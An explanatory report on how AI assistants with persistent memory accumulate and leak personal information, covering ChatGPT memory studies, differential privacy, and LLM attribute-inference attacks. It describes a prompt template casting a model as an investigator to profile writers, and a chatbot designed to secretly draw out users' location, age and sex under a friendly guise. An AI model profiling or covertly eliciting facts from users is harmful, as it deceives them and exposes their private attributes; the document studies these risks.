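# Cumulative privacy loss when users confide in AI assistants with persistent memory

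## What does an assistant with memory keep, and who could learn from it?

An AI assistant with persistent memory stores information about a user in one conversation and uses it in later ones. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude all have this feature. It saves users from repeating themselves, so someone who once mentions being vegetarian gets vegetarian recipes from then on. But it also means that replies can reveal information from earlier conversations as well as the current one. A reply in June can carry traces of something the user confided in January, and someone who sees many replies may piece together a fact that no single reply contains.

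Cumulative privacy loss is the total that an onlooker can learn about a user over months or years of use. Computer scientists can quantify it using differential privacy, which limits how much any output may depend on protected data, and its composition rules, which add up the loss from many outputs. Whether these tools can bound what a long-running assistant reveals about one person depends first on what the assistant stores and who can see each part of it.

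### How an assistant writes and reads its notes

As the lawyers Loomba and Leong (2026) explain in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, an assistant's memory almost always consists of pieces of text that the software around the model saves and gives back to it alongside new messages. This doesn't change the model's parameters.

Products differ in when they write those notes. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a test of how models misuse stored memories, describes ChatGPT as extracting memories turn by turn and Claude as extracting them at the end of each conversation. Claude has since moved closer to ChatGPT's pattern, and now adds topics to memory during the chat, as Anthropic announced in August 2026 in *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. A few organisations still have the older version, which rewrites a single summary every 24 hours.

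Reading is simpler than one might expect. Pulipaka and colleagues write the stored statements about a user $u$ as a set $\mathcal{M}_u = \{m_1, \dots, m_n\}$ and the user's new question as $q$. In the plainest design, which they find in many deployed assistants, the model receives

$$p = [\mathcal{M}_u \parallel q],$$

where the double bar means that the software joins the two texts end to end. Every note goes into the prompt, relevant or not. The alternative is retrieval: the software searches the store for passages related to the question and supplies only the matches. Claude works this way when a user asks it to look through past chats, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*, a help page.

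Marta, an invented user, is a bookkeeper. In March she asks an assistant to draft an email to her manager about moving the Tuesday meeting, because she has a clinic appointment every Tuesday morning. The assistant stores two notes, that she is a bookkeeper and that she is busy at a clinic on Tuesday mornings. In April she asks for cheap dinners that won't raise her blood sugar. Both March notes are added to the prompt, though neither is useful for the menu, and the assistant stores a third note, that she prefers inexpensive, low-sugar dinners. In June she asks for a packing list for a week's walking holiday. She mentions neither health nor food, but all three notes are in the prompt, and the list includes oat biscuits instead of sweets and a reminder to eat at regular hours.

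Marta's record, meaning everything the memory holds about her at that moment, consists of three short notes. None of them mentions diabetes, but anyone who read the record would suspect it, and an attentive reader of the packing list might begin to suspect it too.

### What ChatGPT stored about 80 people

Real records are longer than Marta's. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users. The users requested their files from OpenAI under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds on them. They then donated the files to the researchers.

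The donations come from a larger collection described in *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 300 people through Prolific, a site for paid research participants, and gathered their files between July 2025 and January 2026. Donors needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, so they used ChatGPT more than most people do. Collecting these histories has an advantage over watching volunteers chat, because they go back as far as December 2022 and people wrote most of them without knowing that a researcher would read them.

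The exported files log each time ChatGPT used an internal tool called "bio" to write to its memory. Dash and colleagues traced every log line back to the message that triggered it. They found entries for 65 of the 80 users, spread over 1,058 conversations. Those conversations contain 22,971 user messages, and roughly one in eleven led to a memory entry.

Dash and colleagues searched the triggering messages for phrases such as "remember", "note that" and "add to memory", and found an explicit request behind only 84 entries, or 4%. ChatGPT had created the other 96% without being asked. The true share is probably somewhat lower, because a keyword search misses requests phrased in other ways, the search terms the study lists are English, and 30 of the 65 users wrote mainly in other languages. Even after a generous correction, most entries would still be ones that nobody had requested. This fits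 poorly with OpenAI's later statement that the feature relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember something.

Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, label each memory entry using the GDPR's definitions. It marked 28% as containing personal data and 7% as containing data in the law's special categories, which include health, religion and ethnicity. The labels are rough, because the model agreed with human annotators 74% of the time on average, compared with 88% agreement among the annotators themselves. The 28% figure looks low under the GDPR, which counts any information relating to an identifiable person as personal data, because an entry in someone's account nearly always relates to that person.

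The figures are starker for people than for entries. About 91% of participants had personal data in memory, 54% had special-category data, and 35% had health information, although OpenAI stated in its documentation that it had trained ChatGPT not to remember sensitive details unless the user asked.

Dash and colleagues also found that 52% of entries held psychological insights, which they define as statements about what a person wants, intends, feels, believes, knows or perceives. Some are intimate. One entry recorded a fear of failure in major career decisions, and another recorded that the user had been lonely despite having friends and family. But the category is broad. Desires account for 73% of the psychological entries and emotions for 14%, and one published example is a user who described their hair as looking like a basket of bananas. The 52% is best read as the share of the record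 that concerns a person's mind and plans, much of which is harmless taken alone.

The headline figure, that 84% of the memories are grounded in what the user said, measures how much of an entry's wording also appears somewhere in the user's full history. That history includes earlier memory entries, which ChatGPT wrote. The overlap is 47% when an entry is compared only with the message that triggered it.

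A second test is more informative. Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether each entry followed from the user's history:

| Judgement | Share of entries |
|---|---|
| Directly stated or paraphrased | 77% |
| Logically inferred | 14% |
| Weakly supported | 5% |
| Unsupported or contradicted | 4% |

About three quarters of a typical record repeats what the user disclosed. Most of the rest is conclusions that ChatGPT drew, a few of them wrong. When one user asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT recorded "User likes Nirvana", which the judge rated as weakly supported.

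According to *Dreaming*, OpenAI's own history of the memory feature, in April 2024 ChatGPT began saving the kind of entries that Dash and colleagues counted. A year later OpenAI added "dreaming", a background process that assembles memories from past chats. It was therefore already running when the donors requested their files, and a count of "bio" entries would presumably miss the memories it produced.

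In June 2026 OpenAI replaced the combination with a more capable system that runs on dreaming alone. Bonifacic (2026) reported the launch on June 4 in *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*. In OpenAI's own tests, correct recall of facts about the user rose from 67.9% to 82.8%, according to Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory*.

ChatGPT's new memory continually updates a broad summary instead of keeping a list of separate items, though some users can still switch back to the list. Depending on plan and region, it can draw on past chats, uploaded files and connected accounts such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*. Users can read a summary of what it holds, but OpenAI says the summary leaves things out.

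The assistant can also access more material than in 2025. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) list connections to bank accounts, credit reports and health data, and "dots", agents that keep working between conversations. The percentages from the donated files may not apply to this system. The share of memory that users explicitly request has most likely fallen further, since dreaming is meant to pick up context without being asked.

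### Who is in a position to learn something

An observer is anyone who might learn about the user through the assistant. Observers see such different things that a safeguard against one can be useless against another.

The provider sees the most because it runs the memory and stores the conversations behind it. Marta's provider, for example, has her question about blood sugar in her own words. Making the assistant's replies more discreet doesn't limit what the provider knows. For personal accounts, OpenAI may use chats and remembered information to improve its models while the relevant setting is on. It may also use context for limited safety purposes even when memory is off.

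An outside recipient or application sees only what the assistant passes on or produces, but that can include the notes themselves. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* gives the example of a user who asks the design application Canva for a flyer. With memory on, Canva may access the fact that the user has a dog-walking business, although the user didn't mention it in the request. The application may also receive the user's IP address, device details and approximate location, according to OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*, and its own privacy policy then governs the data. Signing in to another product with a ChatGPT account passes on the user's name, email address and profile picture, but no memory.

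Other recipients have no access to the notes. Marta's manager, for example, receives an email that the assistant drafted. *DP-MemView* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a memory with a privacy guarantee, describes a meal-planning application that cannot read the user's memory and may not ask about diabetes. But it can keep requesting meal plans. The advice it receives repeatedly takes account of blood sugar, and after enough plans the application can infer that the user has diabetes. Kim and colleagues assume a stricter separation than ChatGPT's connected apps provide, since those apps may receive relevant memories directly. The example shows that blocking access to the notes would not be enough to keep the diagnosis private.

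The last observer is anyone who obtains the record, such as a thief with the password, a partner at an unlocked laptop, or someone who gets hold of an exported file. Anthropic includes all memory data in its data exports, and a note can remain after the chat it came from is gone. This observer may see less than the provider but can read Marta's notes in a minute, whereas reading two years of her chats would take days.

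An observer's transcript is everything the observer sees over a series of interactions. The meal planner's transcript consists of its own requests and the replies to them, while a thief's may be a single file.

### Stating a fact and giving it away

An attribute is a fact about a user, such as age, income or a diagnosis. An observer can learn it through direct disclosure or attribute inference. In direct disclosure, a reply or a record states the attribute. For example, one of the donated entries states, in Italian, that the user has rheumatoid arthritis. Attribute inference means working out an attribute from text that need not state it. Inferential leakage occurs when an assistant's reply lets a reader infer an attribute, such as a diagnosis, that the reply never names. Marta's packing list is a weak example, and a year of low-sugar meal plans would be a strong one.

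Direct disclosure is easier to police than inference because software can search for specific words. A search for "diabetes" finds nothing in Marta's record. By default, Claude stores no notes on health, which should keep out a diagnosis, but it is much less clear whether that would keep out a liking for low-sugar dinners.

### Privacy loss as a shift in odds

Inference comes in degrees, so measuring it takes more than checking whether a secret is out. A natural measure is how far an output moves an observer's beliefs, and the arithmetic is easiest in odds. A probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, then says:

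$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\Pr[\text{output} \mid \text{diagnosis}]}{\Pr[\text{output} \mid \text{no diagnosis}]}$$

The fraction is the probability that the assistant produces this output if the user has the diagnosis, divided by the probability that it does so if the user does not. If the output is equally likely either way, the fraction is 1 and the observer has learned nothing about the diagnosis. The privacy loss of an output is the natural logarithm of this fraction, which equals the change the output causes in the logarithm of the observer's odds.

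Differential privacy puts a ceiling on that shift. Imagine two records, $M$ and $M'$, that are identical except for the protected data. In the form that Kim and colleagues use, a system satisfies the definition if, for every set $O$ of possible transcripts,

$$\Pr[\text{transcript in } O \mid M] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[\text{transcript in } O \mid M'],$$

and the same holds with $M$ and $M'$ exchanged. The number $\varepsilon$, epsilon, sets the limit, and $e$ is the constant 2.718. An epsilon of 0 means that the protected data have no influence at all on what the observer sees. The larger the epsilon, the more the data may show. This version is called pure because the inequality has no exceptions; looser versions tolerate a small probability of failure.

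The protected unit is the part that may differ between the two records. It can be one document, one whole person or all the notes that bear on one attribute. Kim and colleagues choose the last option, which for Marta's diabetes means both the clinic note and the dinner note.

To meet the definition while using protected data, a system has to add randomness. Suppose an assistant gave low-sugar menus to every user with notes like Marta's and to nobody else. One such menu would reveal that a user had such notes, and no finite epsilon would bound the privacy loss. Now suppose the assistant picks the low-sugar menu about 88% of the time when the notes point to diabetes and about 12% of the time when they do not. The ratio is about 7.4, or $e^2$, so epsilon is 2. With this randomness, about one diabetic user in eight gets the ordinary menu.

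Let an observer start out giving Marta a 1% chance of having diabetes. On seeing the low-sugar menu, the observer multiplies odds of 1 to 99 by 7.4, and the probability rises to about 6.9%. A pure bound of 2 allows no output to push it higher. With a bound of 8 the factor is nearly 3,000, and the same observer could end up at about 96.8%. The ceilings also depend on where the observer starts:

| Epsilon | Largest factor on the odds | Ceiling from a 1% starting belief | Ceiling from a 10% starting belief |
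|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 23.2% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 6.9% | 45.1% |
| 4 | 54.6 | 35.5% | 85.8% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 96.8% | 99.7% |

These are worst cases, and a typical output may shift the observer's beliefs far less. The factor holds whatever the observer already believed and however clever they are, as long as the two possibilities being compared differ only within the protected unit. It covers only the outputs included in the calculation, not what the observer learns elsewhere, such as from Marta's colleagues. If an epsilon of 2 covers one menu, a second menu drawn from the same notes adds to the privacy loss, and the total has to be calculated using composition.

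## What can a language model infer from what someone writes?

A person would need days to read two years of Marta's chats, but a language model can read several pages of someone's writing in seconds, for a few cents, and list guesses about the writer. Computer scientists call this an attribute inference attack. It requires only the text and access to a chatbot, with no hacking or specially trained model.

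### From comments to guesses

Most later studies follow the method of Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*. The observer gathers everything that one person wrote, such as all the comments under one username on the discussion site Reddit. A program then places that text, $t$, between two fixed passages:

$$p = [\text{task} \parallel t \parallel \text{answer format}].$$

The first passage gives the model the role of an experienced investigator and lists the attributes to guess. The second contains instructions to reason step by step and then make three guesses per attribute, starting with the most likely. It also lists the permitted answers for attributes such as income. To profile the next person, the program changes only $t$. Marta's three stored notes could be used as $t$.

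Staab and colleagues illustrate the attack with invented comments modelled on real ones. In one, the writer complains about always getting stuck at an intersection on the way to work "waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4, the strongest of the models they tested, named Melbourne, because drivers there are known for this manoeuvre. In another, the writer's only clear memory from first grade is watching the 1969 moon landing on television. First-graders are about six, so the writer was born around 1963 and would be about 60 in 2023.

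Researchers score the guesses by comparing them with values they take to be true. Staab and colleagues count a guessed age as correct if it is within five years. For places and occupations, they use software to compare the spelling, then GPT-4 to check whether two answers mean the same thing, and a person checks whatever still doesn't match. They count "Ohio" for someone who lives in Cleveland separately, as a less precise answer. Top-1 accuracy is the share of attributes for which the first guess is right, and top-3 accuracy is the share for which any of the three guesses is right.

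### GPT-4 and 520 Reddit profiles

Staab and colleagues ran the attack on 520 public Reddit profiles containing 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016. They tested nine models on eight attributes. GPT-4 reached 85.5% top-1 accuracy and 95.2% top-3 accuracy, while the smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 managed 51%. GPT-4's first guesses were right this often for each attribute:

| Attribute | Top-1 accuracy |
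|---|---|
| Sex | 97.8% |
| Place of birth | 92.7% |
| Relationship status | 91.5% |
| Location | 86.2% |
| Age | 78.3% |
| Occupation | 71.6% |
| Education | 67.8% |
| Income | 62.5% |

The result for location is the most impressive, because the model had to name the place instead of picking from a list. The top-3 figure is less impressive than it looks, because 40% of the labels are for sex, which has only two permitted answers, or relationship status, which has four, so three guesses will almost always include the right one.

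Staab and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 profiled people 240 times faster than human investigators and at a hundredth of the cost. Two of the researchers spent a week on the profiles, or 112 hours of work, which would cost about $2,250 at $20 an hour. GPT-4 took 27.5 minutes and cost about $20, less than four cents a person. The speed estimate depends on running eight requests at once. One at a time, the model would be about 30 times faster than a person, which is still enough to make profiling thousands of strangers practical.

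### Who decided what was true

The researchers labelled the Reddit profiles by reading them, with help from search engines and forum names, which the models did not have. They did not ask the users how old they were or where they lived, so the 85.5% measures agreement with careful human readers. When two of those readers labelled the same profiles, they agreed on 222 of the 246 attributes that both felt reasonably sure about, or 90%, so GPT-4 agreed with the labels nearly as often as the humans agreed with each other.

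A bigger limitation is that most of the attributes went unscored. With 520 profiles and eight attributes, there were 4,160 facts to find, and the main experiment scores 1,066 of them, about a quarter. For the rest, the readers found nothing or weren't confident enough. The experiment shows that when a person can work out a fact from someone's comments, GPT-4 usually can too. It doesn't measure how often an ordinary user gives a fact away.

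The choice of forums also helped the model. Staab and colleagues took comments only from 381 forums that they expected to reveal personal attributes, including forums for individual cities and forums called "beards" and "breastfeeding". The model didn't see the forum names, but people who post in a forum about beards tend to mention having one.

Synthetic data removes doubt about the true values, but it can also leave out misleading text. Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues (2024), in *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference*, had GPT-4 play 300 invented people in simulated Reddit discussions. The researchers had approved every profile in advance, so they knew the right answers. The resulting dataset, SynthPAI, contains 7,823 comments. But the researchers instructed the simulated users to write comments that strongly reflected their profiles without stating the attributes outright.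 They then kept only the labels where a human reader's inference matched the profile, which left 1,110 of a possible 2,400. This excludes every case in which the text would have led a careful reader to the wrong answer, and real conversations surely contain such cases.

Later models have not clearly improved on GPT-4's score in tests of this kind. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, measured how well several models do on unprotected text before testing a defence:

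| Model | Synthetic comments from *Beyond Memorization* | SynthPAI | New Reddit sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 67.6% | 57.1% | 65.7% |
| GPT-4o | 71.2% | 70.6% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.4% | 67.5% | 72.9% |

Staab and colleagues had reported 73.7% for the original GPT-4 on the first set, in a slightly easier version of the task. The flat trend may reflect the texts and labels more than the models, since no model can recover what a comment doesn't contain. These models are also well behind today's best. The Reddit column calls for particular caution because the sample appears to hold only about 70 labels. Every percentage that Yan and colleagues report for it is a multiple of one seventieth. If the sample is that small, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro differ by only four answers.

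One of the 2023 results has a clearer baseline. Staab and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4 could infer gender from tweets, using data from an academic author-profiling competition whose organisers supplied the labels. Half the authors were women, so guessing would score 50%. With no training on the task, GPT-4 correctly identified the gender of 90% of the 1,900 authors, while the best specialised system in the competition had reached 82% on a comparable set. This shows that how people write contains information about their gender, and the result doesn't depend on the researchers' choice of profiles.

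### Real ChatGPT histories

A language model might infer more or less from messages to an assistant than from Reddit posts. Much of what people type is a request to fix code or polish a letter, and the letter may be someone else's. But people also spend months telling an assistant things they would hesitate to post in public.

In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) tested the attack on the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. Participants reported their age and country, and their gender came from the recruitment platform's records, so the true values did not have to be inferred from the chats. The researchers excluded people who had sent ten messages or fewer, but kept others whose messages revealed little. They removed messages in which users identified themselves, for example as a single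 mother, and asked Meta's Llama 3.3 to infer age, country and gender from the rest.

They repeated the attack on growing portions of each history, starting with the first 5%. The table compares the results with the score from always guessing the most common answer, which was India for country, male for gender and 25 to 34 for age.

| Attribute | Commonest answer | First 5% | First 25% | First 50% | Whole history |
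|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 43% | 59% | 75% | 78% | 81% |
| Gender | 66% | 73% | 75% | 76% | 76% |
| Age bracket | 40% | 43% | 49% | 52% | 52% |

The model inferred most of what it could early in each donor's history. Donors had sent about a thousand messages each on average, so the first 5% is about 50 messages, and fewer for a typical user. The model's guesses about gender barely improved after that. Its guesses about country kept improving, but the second half of the history added only three or four points.

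More text sometimes made the model less accurate. It correctly placed 94% of Brazilian users from a quarter of their messages, but 81% from all of them. A longer history contains more evidence, but a model that reads it all at once may not use that evidence well.

The contrast with Reddit is clearest for gender, where accuracy was 98% in the Reddit test and 76% in the ChatGPT test, even though the ChatGPT histories were much longer. The two studies used different models, but selection probably explains much of the gap, because only the Reddit test left out people whose sex a reader couldn't tell.

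Part of the 81% score for country may reflect direct mentions of places. Zaman and Garimella write in their introduction that they removed named entities, which include places, but in their methods section they describe detecting them only for a separate count of disclosures. City names may therefore have stayed in the text. A model can also identify most Brazilians simply because they write in Portuguese.

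Accuracy alone says little about privacy loss. A model that answered "male" for every donor would be right 66% of the time and reveal nothing about anyone. The odds formula separates the two. Llama 3.3 answered "female" for 181 of the 360 women and 56 of the 697 men, so that answer multiplies an observer's odds that the donor is a woman by

$$\frac{181/360}{56/697} \approx 6.3.$$

When the model answers "male", the odds that the donor is a man roughly double. When it answers "Pakistan", the odds that the donor is Pakistani rise by a factor of more than 200, because the model gave that answer for about half of the Pakistani donors and almost never for anyone else. An epsilon of 2 permits a factor of at most 7.4, although that is a worst-case limit and the factors here are averages over a group. Still, they show that attributes with similar accuracy scores can involve very different amounts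 of privacy loss.

The model's errors also follow a pattern. Zaman and Garimella read 600 of its explanations and found that it tended to associate technical topics with men, fluent English with Americans and modern interests with young people. It misclassified 165 of the 360 women as men and put none of the 59 users aged 45 or over in the right age bracket. Not mentioning their gender gave women almost no anonymity, and an advertiser or employer who trusted the output would still act on the many wrong labels.

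The inference experiments described so far cover demographic facts, not health. Demographic facts correlate with vocabulary, place names and topics in ways that a diagnosis may not, so the 85% from Reddit shouldn't be taken as the chance that a model would spot Marta's diabetes. Her questions about blood sugar could make her diabetes much easier to guess than her age, while someone who asked only for spreadsheet formulas would give a model almost no evidence.

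### Personality and changing interests

Personality is harder to infer than country or gender. Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026), in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, collected 62,090 ChatGPT conversations from 668 people. They trained RoBERTa, a small and older language model, to sort people into three levels of each trait, rather than prompting a chatbot to do it. RoBERTa beat chance in several cases. The largest gain they highlight is for extraversion, where using conversations about relationships and personal reflection raised accuracy by 44% relative to the baseline, which would mean about 48% correct if the baseline were one in three. Desmarais (2026) reported in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* that the best accuracy was 61% and that longer chat histories gave better results.

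Other studies give less reason for confidence that models can infer personality. Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, studied 555 interviews in which people discussed their recent experiences. They compared the output of three prompted models with questionnaires that people completed in the same session, and stressed how limited the models' ability was. Zhang, Liao and colleagues, in *Rethinking Personality Assessment from Human-Agent Dialogues*, studied 1,260 rounds of dialogue between people and software agents, and suggest that fewer rounds may be better than more for assessing personality.

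Interests raise a different difficulty, because they change. Wang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *StreamProfileBench*, tested 14 models on more than 120,000 posts by over 7,000 users of five Chinese social platforms. Their set-up resembles an assistant's memory. At each step the model received a new batch of posts, $B_n$, together with the profile $P_{n-1}$ that it had written after the previous batch, and produced an updated profile:

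$$P_n = f(B_n, P_{n-1}).$$

The model also had to pick, from a list of topic tags, the ones the user would use in later posts. A quarter of the tags on each list were correct, so random picking would find 25% of them. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, found 52.3%. The weakest, a small version of Llama 3.1, found 25.2%. All the models kept picking tags for old interests for too long and were slow to pick tags for new ones.

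The more important result for a user with a stored record is that, in a side experiment, carrying the profile forward worked better than starting afresh with each batch or giving the model a long stretch of the raw posts. An observer who wants to know what someone cares about now may learn more from a well-kept summary than from the full archive. However, Wang and colleagues studied interests over only 30 days, so the result may not apply to facts that don't go out of date, such as a place of birth.

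### From attributes to a name

Inferred attributes can also help to identify someone who writes under a pseudonym. According to 2002 research by the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney, cited by Staab and colleagues, a few facts such as location, gender and date of birth are enough to single out half the US population. An observer who inferred these facts from pseudonymous posts could look for the matching person in public data such as voter records, and then link everything else in the posts to that person's name.

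The attack, as Staab and colleagues scored it, falls well short of identifying one person. An age correct to within five years leaves more than 3,600 possible dates of birth. To identify someone, the observer would need further clues, such as an unusual job or a dated event, which a long history is more likely to contain than a handful of comments.

The risk also depends on who has the chat logs. An assistant's provider usually already has the user's name or email address. Re-identification matters more when someone shares or steals the logs without the account details, because the logs then seem anonymous.

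### Chatbots that draw people out

An observer who runs the chatbot can steer the conversation as well as analyze what the user writes. Staab and colleagues built a chatbot that acted as a friendly conversation partner while secretly trying to find out where the user lived, how old they were and whether they were male or female. After each message, it wrote a private summary of what it had learned so far and used this to choose an innocent-looking question.

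Because testing this on real people would raise ethical concerns, the researchers had GPT-4 play both the chatbot and the users. They told the simulated users not to reveal the three facts. Over 224 conversations with 20 invented users, the chatbot's first guess was right 59.2% of the time. It did best on sex, at 67.9%, where a coin toss would get about half. Its 60.3% on location is more impressive, since there are far more cities to choose from. But the task was probably easier than it would be with real people, because the researchers also told the simulated users to be specific and to let their profile show strongly in what they wrote. A wary person can give a vague answer or change the subject.

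*Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (2024) tested how well a chatbot could estimate real people's scores on five major personality traits from conversations with them. The estimates had an average correlation of 0.443 with the participants' scores when the chatbot was instructed to draw out relevant information, and 0.218 when its instructions put more weight on natural conversation. Squaring these correlations shows that the estimates account for about 20% of the differences between people's scores in the first case and 5% in the second.

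## Does a user's exposure grow as sessions add up?

People keep telling an assistant about themselves for as long as they use it. Zaman and Garimella used Llama 3.3 to search all 1.24 million messages in a set of donated ChatGPT histories for personal information, and it flagged 34.5% of them. On average, 52.2% of a donor's flagged messages fell in the first half of the history, close to the 50% that an even spread would give. Jobs and education came up most often, followed by lifestyle and state of mind.

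Exposure doesn't necessarily grow steadily as a user sends more personal messages, because a tenth message about the same job adds little to the first. Some attributes also take more text to infer than others. Country and gender were mostly apparent early in these histories, but when Llama 3.3 settled on the right age bracket, it typically needed 70% of the messages to do so.

*When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026), a study of AI agents that exchange messages, found no evidence that exposure kept growing. In one set of 970 runs, an onlooker saw 311 protected facts for the first time. Of these, 188 appeared between the first and third steps, and only 69 in the last ten of the twenty steps. But those agents had a fixed list of secrets to reveal, while a user keeps sharing new ones.

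Later sessions can matter more than this suggests, either because the assistant's memory changes what the user goes on to say or because a new session gives meaning to an old one. The arithmetic of odds covers both cases. Let $s_i$ be what an observer gets from session $i$, and $A$ the statement that the user has some attribute. Then

$$\log\frac{\Pr[s_1,\dots,s_n \mid A]}{\Pr[s_1,\dots,s_n \mid \text{not } A]} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\frac{\Pr[s_i \mid s_1,\dots,s_{i-1}, A]}{\Pr[s_i \mid s_1,\dots,s_{i-1}, \text{not } A]}.$$

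The total privacy loss from all $n$ sessions is the sum of what each session adds for an observer who has already seen the earlier ones. A session adds close to nothing if it only repeats what earlier sessions revealed, but it can also add far more than it would reveal if read alone. Measuring each session separately and adding up the results may therefore give a total that is much too high or much too low.

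### A loop between the notes and the conversation

Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026), in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, tested whether an assistant that reads its notes during a conversation ends up with a more revealing record. They took 300 respondents' profiles from the US Census Bureau's 2024 American Community Survey, each combining 24 attributes, including age, occupation, income, citizenship, disability and health insurance. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 played each person through 80 sessions, bringing one request to each session. Four models took turns as the assistant: two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek's V4-Flash.

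After each session, the assistant's model summarised the conversation $\tau_s$, and the software added the summary $\sigma(\tau_s)$ to the end of the record:

$$m_s = m_{s-1} \oplus \sigma(\tau_s).$$

The assistant received its record, $m_{s-1}$, at the start of session $s$ in one condition and received nothing in the other, although the record kept growing in the background. The simulated people and their requests were the same in both conditions, so any systematic difference between the finished records comes from the assistant having read its record while chatting.

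Every five sessions, the assistant's model read the whole record and guessed all 24 attributes, much as in the inference attack on Reddit comments. Kaneko and colleagues define leakage as the share of attributes guessed correctly, with less weight on attributes that overlap, such as personal and household income. After 80 sessions it stood as follows:

| Assistant | Reads its notes | Doesn't read them | Gap in points |
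|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 56% | 51% | 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 57% | 8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 56% | 50% | 6 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 60% | 55% | 5 |

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model, extracted more from the same records. It averaged 66.3% with memory and 58.5% without, a gap of 7.8 points.

These percentages include lucky guesses, and six of the 24 attributes have only two possible values, so comparing the columns is more informative than looking at either alone. Even so, most of the leakage occurred without the loop. Someone who talks to an assistant for 80 sessions reveals a great deal if anybody keeps the summaries, and modestly more if the assistant reads them.

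The gap also took time to appear. Early on, the assistant that read its notes could have the less revealing record, and with Qwen this lasted for up to about half the run. Its users wrote less because they had less to repeat. With GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, they wrote 212 words per session, compared with 241 for users whose assistant didn't read its notes. Later, reading the notes increased leakage even though these users still wrote less. A ten-session trial with Qwen might have led researchers to conclude that memory protects privacy.

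### Where the extra disclosures come from

In one of the simulations, a user mentions changing shifts, and the assistant stores this. In a later session, the assistant gives advice that assumes the user works shifts. The user accepts this and adds a new detail, which the assistant also stores.

Kaneko and colleagues call the assistant's part in this a mention, which can be a statement about the user, a request to confirm a particular value, or advice that suits only people with certain values. An open question, such as "Where do you live?", does not count.

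The timing of disclosures suggests that users disclosed more because the assistant mentioned what it remembered. In session 1, when there were no notes to read, about 14% of user messages stated the value of an attribute in both conditions. In the opening messages of later sessions, the figure was about 21% in both. The conditions differed only after the assistant had replied, when 18.5% of user messages stated a value if the assistant read its notes, compared with 12.1% if it didn't. More than a third of the replies written with memory mentioned something the user had disclosed only in an earlier session.

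Users affirmed 28% of the values that the assistant brought up, corrected 5%, and did not respond to nearly all the rest. Values they did not respond to could still enter the record, because the summaries sometimes included the assistant's own assumptions, even though the summarising model had instructions to record only what the user said.

An assistant with memory seems to draw out more about subjects that have already come up than about new ones. When users had already hinted at an attribute, they stated its value for the first time in 1.5 of every 100 messages with memory, compared with 0.7 without. For attributes they had never hinted at, the rates were nearly equal, at 0.6 with memory and 0.5 without.

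### Does the loop feed itself?

A mention might only prompt the user's next message, or it might lead to a new note, which leads to another mention, and so on. To tell these apart, Kaneko and colleagues continued the simulations from session 40 for ten more sessions while a second model edited every reply. The editor deleted all mentions of one randomly chosen group of each user's attributes and left mentions of another group unchanged.

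They first worked out what to expect if mentions had only an immediate effect. They replayed individual replies with and without the mentions, and found that each 1,000 deletions prevented 5.1 first-time statements of a value in the user's next message. The editor made about 1.8 deletions per attribute over the ten sessions, so the predicted reduction per 1,000 attributes was

$$1.8 \times 5.1 \approx 9.2.$$

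Users stated 58 values for the first time per 1,000 untouched attributes, and 37 per 1,000 attributes whose mentions the editor had deleted. This reduction of 21 is 2.3 times the predicted one. Over the first five sessions the ratio was 1.6, so the excess grew with time, as expected if one mention makes the next more likely. The number of attributes that the model could newly infer from the record also fell, from 96 to 58 per 1,000.

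This is good evidence of a self-reinforcing loop among these simulated users. Their exposure has a limit, though, because each user has only 24 attributes to reveal, and the loop slows as fewer remain.

The design of the memory also affects the size of the gap. In further simulations with a different model playing the users, Qwen leaked 11 points more when it received its entire record than when it had no memory, and DeepSeek leaked 8 points more. When the software supplied only the five summaries most relevant to the current message, the gaps shrank to 6 points for Qwen and 3 for DeepSeek. Kaneko and colleagues also tried several remedies, and a short instruction not to bring up personal attributes removed most of the gap.

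### Why correcting or refusing also reveals something

Suppose Marta's assistant wrongly assumes that she lives with a partner and suggests dinners for two. If she replies that she lives alone, she discloses a fact about her household that the assistant can store. If she says nothing, the mistake may stay in her record. If she declines to discuss it, she may still reveal something.

Wrong assumptions carried over from earlier sessions appeared in about 3% of replies in the simulations. Users corrected 31% of them. The model made a third of them again the next time it read the record. A false entry doesn't reveal the truth about Marta, but anyone who obtains her record may believe the entry.

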